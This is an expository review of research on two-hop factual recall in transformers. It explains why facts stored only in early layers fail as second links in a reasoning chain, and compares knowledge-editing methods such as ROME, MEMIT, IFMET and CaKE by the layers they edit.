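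Both teams used 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 single facts, of which 2,000 were isolated. The other 38,000 facts were composed into 273,600 two-hop training examples, so each fact was the second link in about seven examples on average. The model again had 8 layers. The table gives Zili Zhang and colleagues' results after 3.5 million training steps.

| First fact | Second fact | Test questions | Accuracy |
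|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | Composed | 3,000 | About 100% |
| Isolated | Composed | 3,000 | Over 80% |
| Composed | Isolated | 3,000 | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | 1,987 | Almost 0% |

The model knew all the single facts, but an isolated fact worked only as a first link.

Ye and colleagues narrowed down the cause by never using some composed facts as second links in training, while still using them as first links. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts as second links, and its other scores didn't change. Evidently, training on a fact as a first link doesn't teach the model to use it as a second link. Facts that appeared more often as second links also became usable sooner.

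The difference between the two places arises partly because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The state at "boss" is therefore the same in "Ann boss" as in "Ann boss hometown", so training on the single fact "Ann boss" directly trains the first lookup of the two-hop question. Training on "Ben hometown" does not directly train the second lookup, because "hometown" follows "Ben" in the single fact but "boss" in the question.

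Isolated facts took much longer than composed facts to become usable as first links. Ye and colleagues found that the layer-5 states representing the same bridge entity gradually came to point in the same direction, whichever fact had produced them. This happened first for composed facts and later for isolated ones, and the matching test score rose at the same time in each case. Isolated facts eventually worked as first links with 80% composed facts, but never with 50% or 30%.

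The model correctly answers questions about facts it has never combined, so "illusory", Ye and colleagues' word for this success, seems too harsh. They use it because the isolated facts only reuse a representation shaped by the composed facts, but sharing a representation is a good way to answer such questions. In three-hop questions, too, an isolated fact worked only as the first link.

### What late layers learn from a single fact

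Zili Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why training on "Ben hometown" doesn't teach the late layers where Ben comes from. They first confirmed with the logit lens that layer 5 represents the bridge entity at "boss". Early in training, after 3,000 steps, the final answer was probable before the bridge entity had clearly formed, which suggests the model had only memorised the answers.

Next, they tested whether the model could use a state for Ben from one context in another. Suppose Ben is both Ann's boss and Cleo's neighbour. They replaced the layer-5 state at "boss" in "Ann boss hometown" with the one at "neighbour" in "Cleo neighbour", and checked whether the model still answered "Lima". Early in training it usually didn't. Swaps from composed facts began to work as the model learned to answer new questions about composed facts. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, as those facts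 became usable as first links. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model depended on that state.

These curves rise together, which doesn't prove that one causes the other. But Ye and colleagues ran a stricter version of the test, patching the state for Ben into a question about someone else. If that question ended in "employer", the patch counted as a success only if the model named Ben's employer. The patch worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation. So by the end of training the state functions as "Ben", and the remaining problem must be in the second lookup.

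To examine the late layers, Zili Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final state at the last token from an earlier state at the same token, using only a matrix $W$:

$$h^{8} \approx W h^{\ell}.$$

From layer 5, this worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions. They conclude that the late layers only convert an answer into an output for single facts, but have to reason for two-hop questions. The two-hop result is weaker evidence than it looks, because at layer 5 the information about Ben is still at "boss", and no function of the state at "hometown" alone, linear or not, could recover it.

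Blocking attention gives better evidence. For single facts, Zili Zhang and colleagues stopped the relation token from attending to the entity, three layers at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when they blocked the early layers but hardly changed when they blocked layers 6–8. For two-hop questions, they stopped "hometown" from attending to "boss". Blocking the early layers had almost no effect, but blocking layers 6–8 brought accuracy close to zero.

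When the model reads "Ben hometown", its early layers retrieve "Lima" and its late layers only have to pass it on, so training does not lead the late layers to store the fact. In "Ann boss hometown", the late layers receive "Ben" and "hometown" and have to look up the answer. They can do this for composed facts, which appeared as second links in training, but not for isolated ones.

### Teaching the late layers directly

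If this explanation is right, training the late layers to do the lookup should fix the problem. Zili Zhang and colleagues started from the fully trained model and repeated these steps:

1. Train on the ordinary data for a while, so that the model keeps its existing abilities.
2. Collect the layer-5 states that represent each entity and relation in the two-hop training examples.
3. For each isolated fact, feed the states for its entity and relation straight into layer 6.
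4. Train layers 6–8 to give the right answer.

This raised accuracy substantially on both failing sets, although the extra training included no new two-hop questions. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run. The improvement is the best evidence for the explanation, because only the late layers were trained, and only on single facts.

The result resembles Feng and colleagues' finding in OLMo-7b that training only the last 8 layers on facts about mayors made those facts work well as second links. But those layers learned from ordinary sentences, while here the researchers had to supply each fact as a pair of internal states. A closer comparison would freeze layers 1–5 of the small model before any training on the isolated facts, then train layers 6–8 on those facts in the usual format, without supplying the internal states.

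Two variations show that the input to the late layers also matters. In one, Zili Zhang and colleagues fed the token embeddings for all the single facts into layer 5 during training. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but fell from over 80% to 6% when only the first was, and reached just 4% when both were. In the other, they trained the two halves of the network separately on the single facts, which raised the 6% to 25% and the 4% to 15%. Late layers can evidently learn a fact as a second link and still be unable to read a bridge entity that comes from an isolated first fact.

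### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer doesn't need a separate copy of the facts in its late layers. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2024 by giving layers 5–8 the same weights as layers 1–4. Their model learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than composed ones. Zili Zhang and colleagues extended the test to a second architecture and to Wikidata5M, a large collection of real-world facts. The table gives the looped models' accuracy in per cent.

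| First fact / second fact | GPT-style, symbols | Llama-style, symbols | GPT-style, real facts | Llama-style, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed / composed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Isolated / composed | 97 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Composed / isolated | 97 | 83 | 79 | 74 |
| Isolated / isolated | 84 | 54 | 66 | 62 |

On the two sets where the ordinary model scored close to zero, the GPT-style model reached 97% and 84% with symbols, and the Llama-style model reached 74% and 62% with real facts. The results for real facts have no ordinary model for comparison, but guessing is unlikely to explain them, because Zili Zhang and colleagues filtered the questions so that no answer was correct for more than a fifth of questions with the same pair of relations.

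The looped model's improvement is more certain than its exact scores. Its accuracy in the main results is 97% when only the first fact is isolated and 84% when both are, but an appendix reports about 80% and 60%. The higher figures may come from a deeper network, since looped models with more layers did better in a separate test. In that test, a looped model with only 4 layers correctly answered about 10% of the questions with two isolated facts.

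*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compares a block of 4 layers run twice with an ordinary 8-layer model, which does the same amount of computation. Only the looped model learned to combine isolated facts, even though the logit lens could read the bridge entity inside the ordinary model. Running the block four times instead of twice cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000.

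Kohli and colleagues also found that extra loops at test time let models answer questions with more hops than they were trained on. The best models trained on up to 12 hops could handle up to 19, but too many loops made the answers worse.

#### When the bridge entity is new to its role

In all these tests, the entities in isolated facts also appear in composed ones. A model may never have used Ben's hometown as a second link, but it has probably used Ben's employer, so it has had practice with Ben as a bridge entity. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed this practice for some entities by making two separate groups of 500 entities that shared the same relations, and giving two-hop training examples for only one group.

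An ordinary looped model got 71.1% of new questions right in the group with examples and 8.3% in the other group. A single loop was enough to recall every fact, so storage can't have been the problem. The model also found the bridge entity in both groups, giving it a probability of almost 1 after one loop.

The vector it passed to the second loop, however, wasn't much like the entity's token embedding, which is the input it had learned to use. In the group without examples, their cosine similarity was 0.27, where 1 would mean the same direction. In the looped model that Zili Zhang and colleagues trained, a nearly identical measure was 0.68, which may be why looping worked so much better there. Their data also had more two-hop examples per composed fact, 7.2 against 2.

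To test whether this mismatch mattered, Fu and colleagues mixed the state between the loops with the embedding $e$ of the token it made most probable:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha e.$$

Without any change to the weights, accuracy in the group without examples rose from 8.3% to 25.9% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and approached 100% at about $\alpha = 0.5$. The model already had the fact and the right bridge entity, but the entity was not in a form it could use. Shi found the same kind of failure in large pretrained models.

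Fu and colleagues based the DiscoLoop architecture on this result. It adds the embedding automatically between loops. It scored nearly perfectly with symbols and about 95% on the harder group when the facts were in simple English. But on the corpus that Zhang and Chen designed, DiscoLoop answered almost none of the questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-hop training examples.

### Changing the training data instead

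An ordinary transformer can also learn to use isolated facts if it sees them in the right format. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a standard 8-layer model on a smaller set of 200 entities and 20 relations. They presented each single fact a second time with a meaningless token in front, such as "filler Ben hometown". This puts "hometown" in third place, as in "Ann boss hometown". The model eventually answered all the questions about isolated facts, while the same model trained without the extra format answered almost none.

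The format worked only under certain conditions. When Venuto and Venuto used it for the isolated facts but not the composed ones, the model failed on the isolated facts. When they used it for only some of the isolated facts, the model partly succeeded. Without any two-hop examples, the model couldn't even answer the questions about composed facts.

It isn't obvious why a filler token helps, because the early layers can still read "Ben" and look up the answer on their own. The model may already handle a relation in third place by waiting until layer 5, then combining it with whatever entity the second position represents. Composed facts in the new format fit this routine, since the late layers already store them. If the model handles isolated facts the same way, the late layers have to learn those too. That would also explain why the composed facts had to share the format. Venuto and Venuto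 suggest a similar link between the two kinds of fact, but they didn't check which layers stored them.

The result shows that the failure isn't built into ordinary transformers. It is less clear how well the method scales, because on the full set of 2,000 entities the model had only partly learned to use the isolated facts when training ended.

They also tried the repetition method of Lin and colleagues, but without two-hop examples it gave no correct answers. That method seems to rely on direct links, which may become impractical when there are many relations.

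### From small models to pretrained ones

Real text combines facts less often than these datasets do. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) found that small transformers need roughly 3.6 two-hop examples per single fact to generalise even slowly. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the ratio is only about 0.5, according to Zili Zhang and colleagues. Raising the ratio to 6.25 by adding facts and examples let a model answer new questions about composed facts, but still not about isolated ones. Zili Zhang and colleagues had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata5M for their own test with real facts.

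The problem persists when the training text is worded naturally. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. They then asked the models questions such as when someone's friend was born. For some of the people, pretraining also included text that combined two facts. For the rest, pretraining included no such text, and the biographies of their friends and enemies didn't combine facts either.

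The models got only 1–2% of the two-hop questions about this second group right, even when they could answer 97% of the single-fact questions. Nine ways of adding combined facts about the first group made no difference to the second. Larger models didn't help either, at least up to 774 million parameters. For the people they covered, the additions raised accuracy on questions absent from fine-tuning to as much as 76%. But this worked only if some of the added text left out the bridge entity, because models trained on text that always named it learned almost nothing about answering without it.

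Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see facts combined in pretraining before it can combine them itself. Their test can't show which link fails, because both facts in each failing question came from people without combined examples. The conclusion is also too strong for large pretrained models. OLMo-7b could often use new facts about mayors as the second link in a question, although no training text had used them that way.

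The likely reason is that OLMo-7b's late layers did learn the new facts, as the weight resets suggested. Nief and colleagues also found that late MLPs help to retrieve new facts in other pretrained models. The claim that late layers only pass on an answer from earlier layers therefore describes what these small transformers learned from three-token facts, not late layers in general. The small models may be a better guide to which new facts are easiest to use. In them, an isolated fact works as the first link in a chain if the second is well practised, and pretrained models also chain a new fact to a familiar one more easily than they chain two new facts.

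Ye and colleagues warn that large models hold far richer knowledge than the study's symbolic dataset contains, and probably combine it differently. When they repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model went through the same stages, but its accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact fluctuated a lot.

Looped language models now exist at a more realistic scale. Ouro, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), runs all its layers four times for each token. In tests on invented relationships between people, looped models generally learned multi-hop questions from fewer examples than ordinary models of the same size. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studied what the later loops contribute in Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Copying attention queries from a later loop into the first restored correct answers to artificial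 two-hop questions. With natural questions, the effect was weaker in the 2.6-billion-parameter model and absent in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. These questions gave the facts in the prompt, so they don't show whether looping makes facts in the weights easier to chain. Fu and colleagues pretrained looped models with 440 million parameters, and DiscoLoop raised the average score on seven general benchmarks from 49.3 to 50.5. Those benchmarks don't isolate two-hop recall either.

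Another difference is that most of the small transformers train only on the final answer, whereas language models train on every token. Training on answers alone had worked for two of Zhang and Chen's looped models, but with training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell. Removing the parts of the training signal that depended on the particular training set raised the peak accuracy but didn't prevent the decline, which began in the second hop while the model could still recall both facts.

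## Choosing which layers to edit when a fact changes

If a late layer doesn't store a fact, it can't supply that fact as the second link in a chain of reasoning. When a fact changes, some layers may also still hold the old version. *Locate-then-edit*, an influential approach to knowledge editing, is based on the belief that an editor should first find the layer that stores a fact and then rewrite the fact there.

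### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method for each half of this plan. To find a fact, they used *causal tracing*, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every internal state. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the token embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model now usually gets the city wrong.
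3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state $h$ at one layer and token, and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

If $P_*$ is the probability in the noisy run, the indirect effect of the state is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{restore } h}(\text{Seattle}) - P_*(\text{Seattle}).$$

In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state of the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. The peak effect at that token was 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 points for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a fact at the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies it to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of those middle layers could store any fact equally well.

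Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix $W$ in one MLP. It treats the matrix as a memory in which a key vector $k$ retrieves the value $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works as follows:

1. Put short random texts in front of "Space Needle", record the input to $W$ at the last token each time, and average these inputs to get the key $k_*$.
2. Search for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a".
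3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $v_* - Wk_*$ times the fraction

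$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

This fraction should be near 1 for a reworded prompt and near 0 for an unrelated subject. The edit may not apply to a two-hop question that describes the Space Needle without naming it, because the edited layer may never receive a key like $k_*$.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by editing false facts from their CounterFact dataset into GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of reworded ones. For prompts about similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable than the edited one in 78.9% of cases, against 83.0% before editing. In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to rewordings best when made at layer 18, close to the peak that tracing had found.

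### Editing a layer that doesn't hold the fact

That agreement was between averages. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues checked it fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and then used ROME to overwrite it at each of nine layers between 1 and 28. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

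$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Hase and colleagues found that a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how easily the fact could be overwritten there. If edits worked best where the old fact is, the two should be positively correlated. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Across three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

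Many layers may be able to store a given fact, and some may happen to do so. In that case, an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

Most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from failures at layer 28, the last layer tested, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer. That left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. The lack of a correlation also held when success was measured by whether the new answer survived rewording or whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same. But none of these measures required the model to infer anything from the new fact. The experiment is good evidence that an edit at almost any layer can produce direct recall, but it leaves open whether the choice of layer affects how well the model infers the new fact's implications.

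### Testing what follows from an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 5,000 edits for testing such consequences. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark tests whether the edited model can give the professions of Prince's siblings, which is a first-hop implication. It also tests whether the model can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which is a second-hop implication because the question describes Prince without naming him. Other tests check whether Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling, whether the edit applies to "Prince Roger Nelson", and whether Prince's other sibling and his mother stay the same.

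Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models, and the edited models did poorly on most of these tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt, which requires no choice of layer, worked better than any of the weight edits.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains with their *MQuAKE* benchmark. They chose chains of two to four facts that GPT-J could recall one by one, then changed between one and four facts in each. For example, they made James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moved the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model then had to name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Each question was asked in three wordings, and the model was counted as correct if it answered at least one of them correctly. The table gives GPT-J's results in per cent, with the results before editing scored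 against the original answers.

| | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop, answer only | Multi-hop, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT (ROME extended to several layers) | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The edited models recalled the new facts when asked directly but failed when a question required chaining facts together. Layer order can't fully explain this, because writing out the steps removes that constraint, and the edited models still scored only about half of what GPT-J had scored before editing, or less. One possible reason is that the model words each step differently from the prompt used to make the edit, which may not trigger the edit.

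### The same edit at different depths

Feng and colleagues argue that their results pose a problem for editing methods that target specific components. If their layer-freezing results also hold for editing, editing early layers should support first-hop implications, and editing late layers should support second-hop ones. To support both, a method would have to change the fact throughout the network.

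He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this test in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They used ROME to edit GPT-J at layer 5, 10, 15 or 20, or at several layers together, and asked two-hop questions from MQuAKE. The edited fact was the first link in 240 questions and the second in 359. In the table, "recall" is accuracy on a reworded question about the edited fact itself, and all figures are percentages.

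| Layers edited | First link: recall | First link: two-hop | Second link: recall | Second link: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5 and 20 | 95.4 | 27.5 | 60.7 | 6.4 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

The single-layer edits follow the predicted pattern. As the edit moved to later layers, the new fact became less useful as the first link in a two-hop question and more useful as the second, even though recall got worse in both cases. Dividing two-hop accuracy by recall roughly corrects for the drop in recall. From layer 5 to layer 20, this ratio falls from 31% to 10% for first links and rises from 5% to 36% for second links. The change is gradual, and all four layers are in the first three-quarters of the network, which Feng and colleagues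 count as early. Usefulness therefore seems to shift steadily with depth instead of switching at one boundary. The second-link gain is small in absolute terms, though, at about 22 extra questions out of 359.

Late edits were harder to recall because, in later layers, a subject's key depends more on the surrounding words. He and colleagues compared keys from original and reworded prompts and found that their cosine similarity averaged about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25. If all keys had the same length and $C$ were the identity matrix, the fraction in ROME's formula would equal this similarity. A reworded prompt would then trigger about 80% of the edit at layer 5 and about 50% at layer 25.

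#### Adding more copies

In the earlier toy model, storing one copy of a fact a quarter of the way up and another three-quarters of the way up gives a usable order for three-quarters of each kind of question. Editing layers 5 and 20 together fell far short of that. It kept the early edit's benefit when the edited fact was the first link, but accuracy was only 6.4% when it was the second link, lower than with layer 20 alone. Editing six layers raised second-link accuracy to 39.8%, and the average over both kinds of question was 31.6%, compared with 16.1% for layer 5 alone.

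Much of that gain may not come from reasoning. When the edited fact is the second link, a model that produces the new answer too readily scores well, as with plain fine-tuning in Shi's experiments. This model did so on CounterFact, where its accuracy on similar subjects fell from 76.3% with one edited layer to 17.0% with six. Accuracy also fell on first-link questions, where repeating the new answer doesn't help.

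The model's writing also got worse. Its fluency score, which drops when text becomes repetitive, fell from 621 to 290. He and colleagues calculated each copy of the edit separately, making each strong enough to work alone, and then added all six to the model. The copies' combined effect was probably far stronger than necessary. MEMIT instead spreads one update over several layers.

### A separate edit for the second lookup

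A late copy may also fail because the editor made it with the wrong prompt. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, but a question that uses the edited fact as its second hop doesn't contain that name. Zhuoran Zhang, Yongxiang Li and colleagues studied this case in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) by applying the logit lens at the last token of two-hop questions in GPT-J. The bridge entity was most visible in layers 15–17 and the answer in layers 21–24. Suppressing the bridge entity at that token in layers 17–19 made the answer less likely, whereas suppressing the subject at the last token of a one-hop question had almost no effect.

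Standard editors don't change the late layers. PMET, a later method in the same family as ROME, edits layers 3–8 of GPT-J. After PMET edits, the model correctly answered 64.3% of two-hop questions when the changed fact was the first link, but 2.9% when it was the second.

Zhuoran Zhang and colleagues therefore built IFMET, which edits each fact twice. To change the capital of Spain to Hartford, it first edits layers 3–8 with PMET, using the prompt "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits layers 16–20 at the last token of a two-hop prompt, "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On 3,000 MQuAKE questions answered without written steps, accuracy was 11.2% with PMET and 23.0% with IFMET. The improvement was largest when the edited facts came at the end of the chain. In those cases, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4% and the share of old answers fell from 41.9% to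 24.3%.

Accuracy also rose from 12.1% to 20.2% when the edits came at the start of the chain, which layer order wouldn't predict. But that group includes chains in which every fact changed, so some of those questions also needed a new fact later in the chain.

The team then removed one part of the method at a time and tested each version on a smaller set of questions. The last column gives the percentage of facts about similar subjects that stayed the same.

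| Version | Layers edited | Multi-hop | Direct recall | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 3–8 | 15.9 | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| IFMET | 3–8 and 16–20 | 28.4 | 99.6 | 69.9 |
| Second edit only | 16–20 | 23.1 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| One-hop prompt for both edits | 3–8 and 16–20 | 17.7 | 100.0 | 77.7 |
| Two-hop prompt, but only early layers | 3–8 | 15.1 | 99.6 | 70.3 |

Editing later layers helped very little without a two-hop prompt, and adding that prompt to early-layer edits didn't help at all. This is the most convincing evidence from editing that depth matters for a fact's implications. Greater familiarity with the test questions can't explain IFMET's advantage over PMET. IFMET is trained on questions that end in the new fact and use the same relations as the test, but so was the version in the last row, which did no better than PMET. A general tendency to repeat the new answer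 can't explain the advantage either, because that version disturbed similar subjects about as much as IFMET did.

With the second edit, the share of facts about similar subjects that wrongly changed was nearly nine percentage points higher than with PMET, and an edit to GPT-J took 9.7 seconds instead of 5.0.

### Training every layer on different text

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also compared an early editor with a late one. ROME changed layer 5, while WISE added new weights to a late layer and used them when the input resembled an edited fact. In Llama 3 8B, ROME did better when the edited fact was the first link (16.7% against 7.8%), and WISE did better when it was the second (67.4% against 49.9%). The pattern was the same in Qwen2.5-7B. The two methods differ in much more than depth, so comparing the two positions within each method is safer than comparing ROME's scores with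 WISE's.

Their own method, CaKE, uses LoRA to train every layer, because they found it hard to identify the best one. It changes the training text instead, adding exercises that resemble the referencing text of Zhang, Li and Wu. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In one exercise, three people wear different colours, and the model must name the citizenship of the person in green. It has to work out who that is and then recall the new fact, so it practises using the fact as the second link. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must say which page shows this person's country, so the new fact is the first link. The clothes and page numbers are arbitrary, so they reveal nothing about the test questions.

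The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE's invented changes, in per cent. Yao and colleagues wrote their own version of IFMET for the comparison.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| ROME | 17.6 | 10.7 |
| WISE | 24.0 | 9.8 |
| IFMET | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| LoRA on the plain facts | 27.6 | 24.9 |
| CaKE | 57.3 | 61.4 |

CaKE's large lead over ordinary LoRA presumably comes from the exercises, because both methods train the model in the same way. Letting a model store a fact in more layers evidently doesn't ensure that it stores the fact usefully. These scores also don't show how much CaKE depends on training all those layers. Training on the same exercises with only the early or only the late layers unfrozen would separate the effect of the exercises from the effect of layer depth.

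Changing every layer with CaKE did little general harm. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 63.0%, and its score on school mathematics rose slightly. ROME changed a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B and lowered the same two scores by 8 and 10 points. The side effects of an edit therefore depend heavily on how a method changes the weights, not just on how many layers it changes.

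### One best layer, or one for each fact

Other recent editing methods still depend on finding the right layer, but the papers differ on whether that layer varies between facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer, so an editing method could find it once and reuse it. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses layers separately for each fact. In Llama 3 8B, it tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases, and it did better than choosing layers at random. The method in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer that responds most strongly to the new fact, then edits the layers on either side as well.

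Causal tracing may still be useful for choosing which layers to edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3, using images as well as text. All three produced the edited answer about 95% of the time. On a finer test of generalisation, editing the last three layers scored 70.9%, layers chosen by causal tracing 75.0%, and layers chosen separately for each input 76.3%.

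When a question relies on an implication of the edited fact, the best layer to edit also depends on where that fact falls in the chain of reasoning. After an election, someone may ask who is married to the British prime minister, or who leads the country where Big Ben stands. The new fact is the first step in answering the first question and the second step in answering the other, and an editor can't know in advance which will be asked. The layer that is best for direct recall could easily be a poor choice for one of them.

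Hase and colleagues asked whether the location of an old fact predicts how easily an edit can replace it, while Feng and colleagues asked what a model can infer from a new fact in a given location, so their findings are compatible. Nobody seems to have combined the two questions. Researchers could repeat the fact-by-fact comparison, measuring accuracy on first-hop and second-hop implications instead of the rewrite score. If tracing still did not predict the results, editors could ignore where the old fact was stored and choose layers only by how people will need to use the new one.
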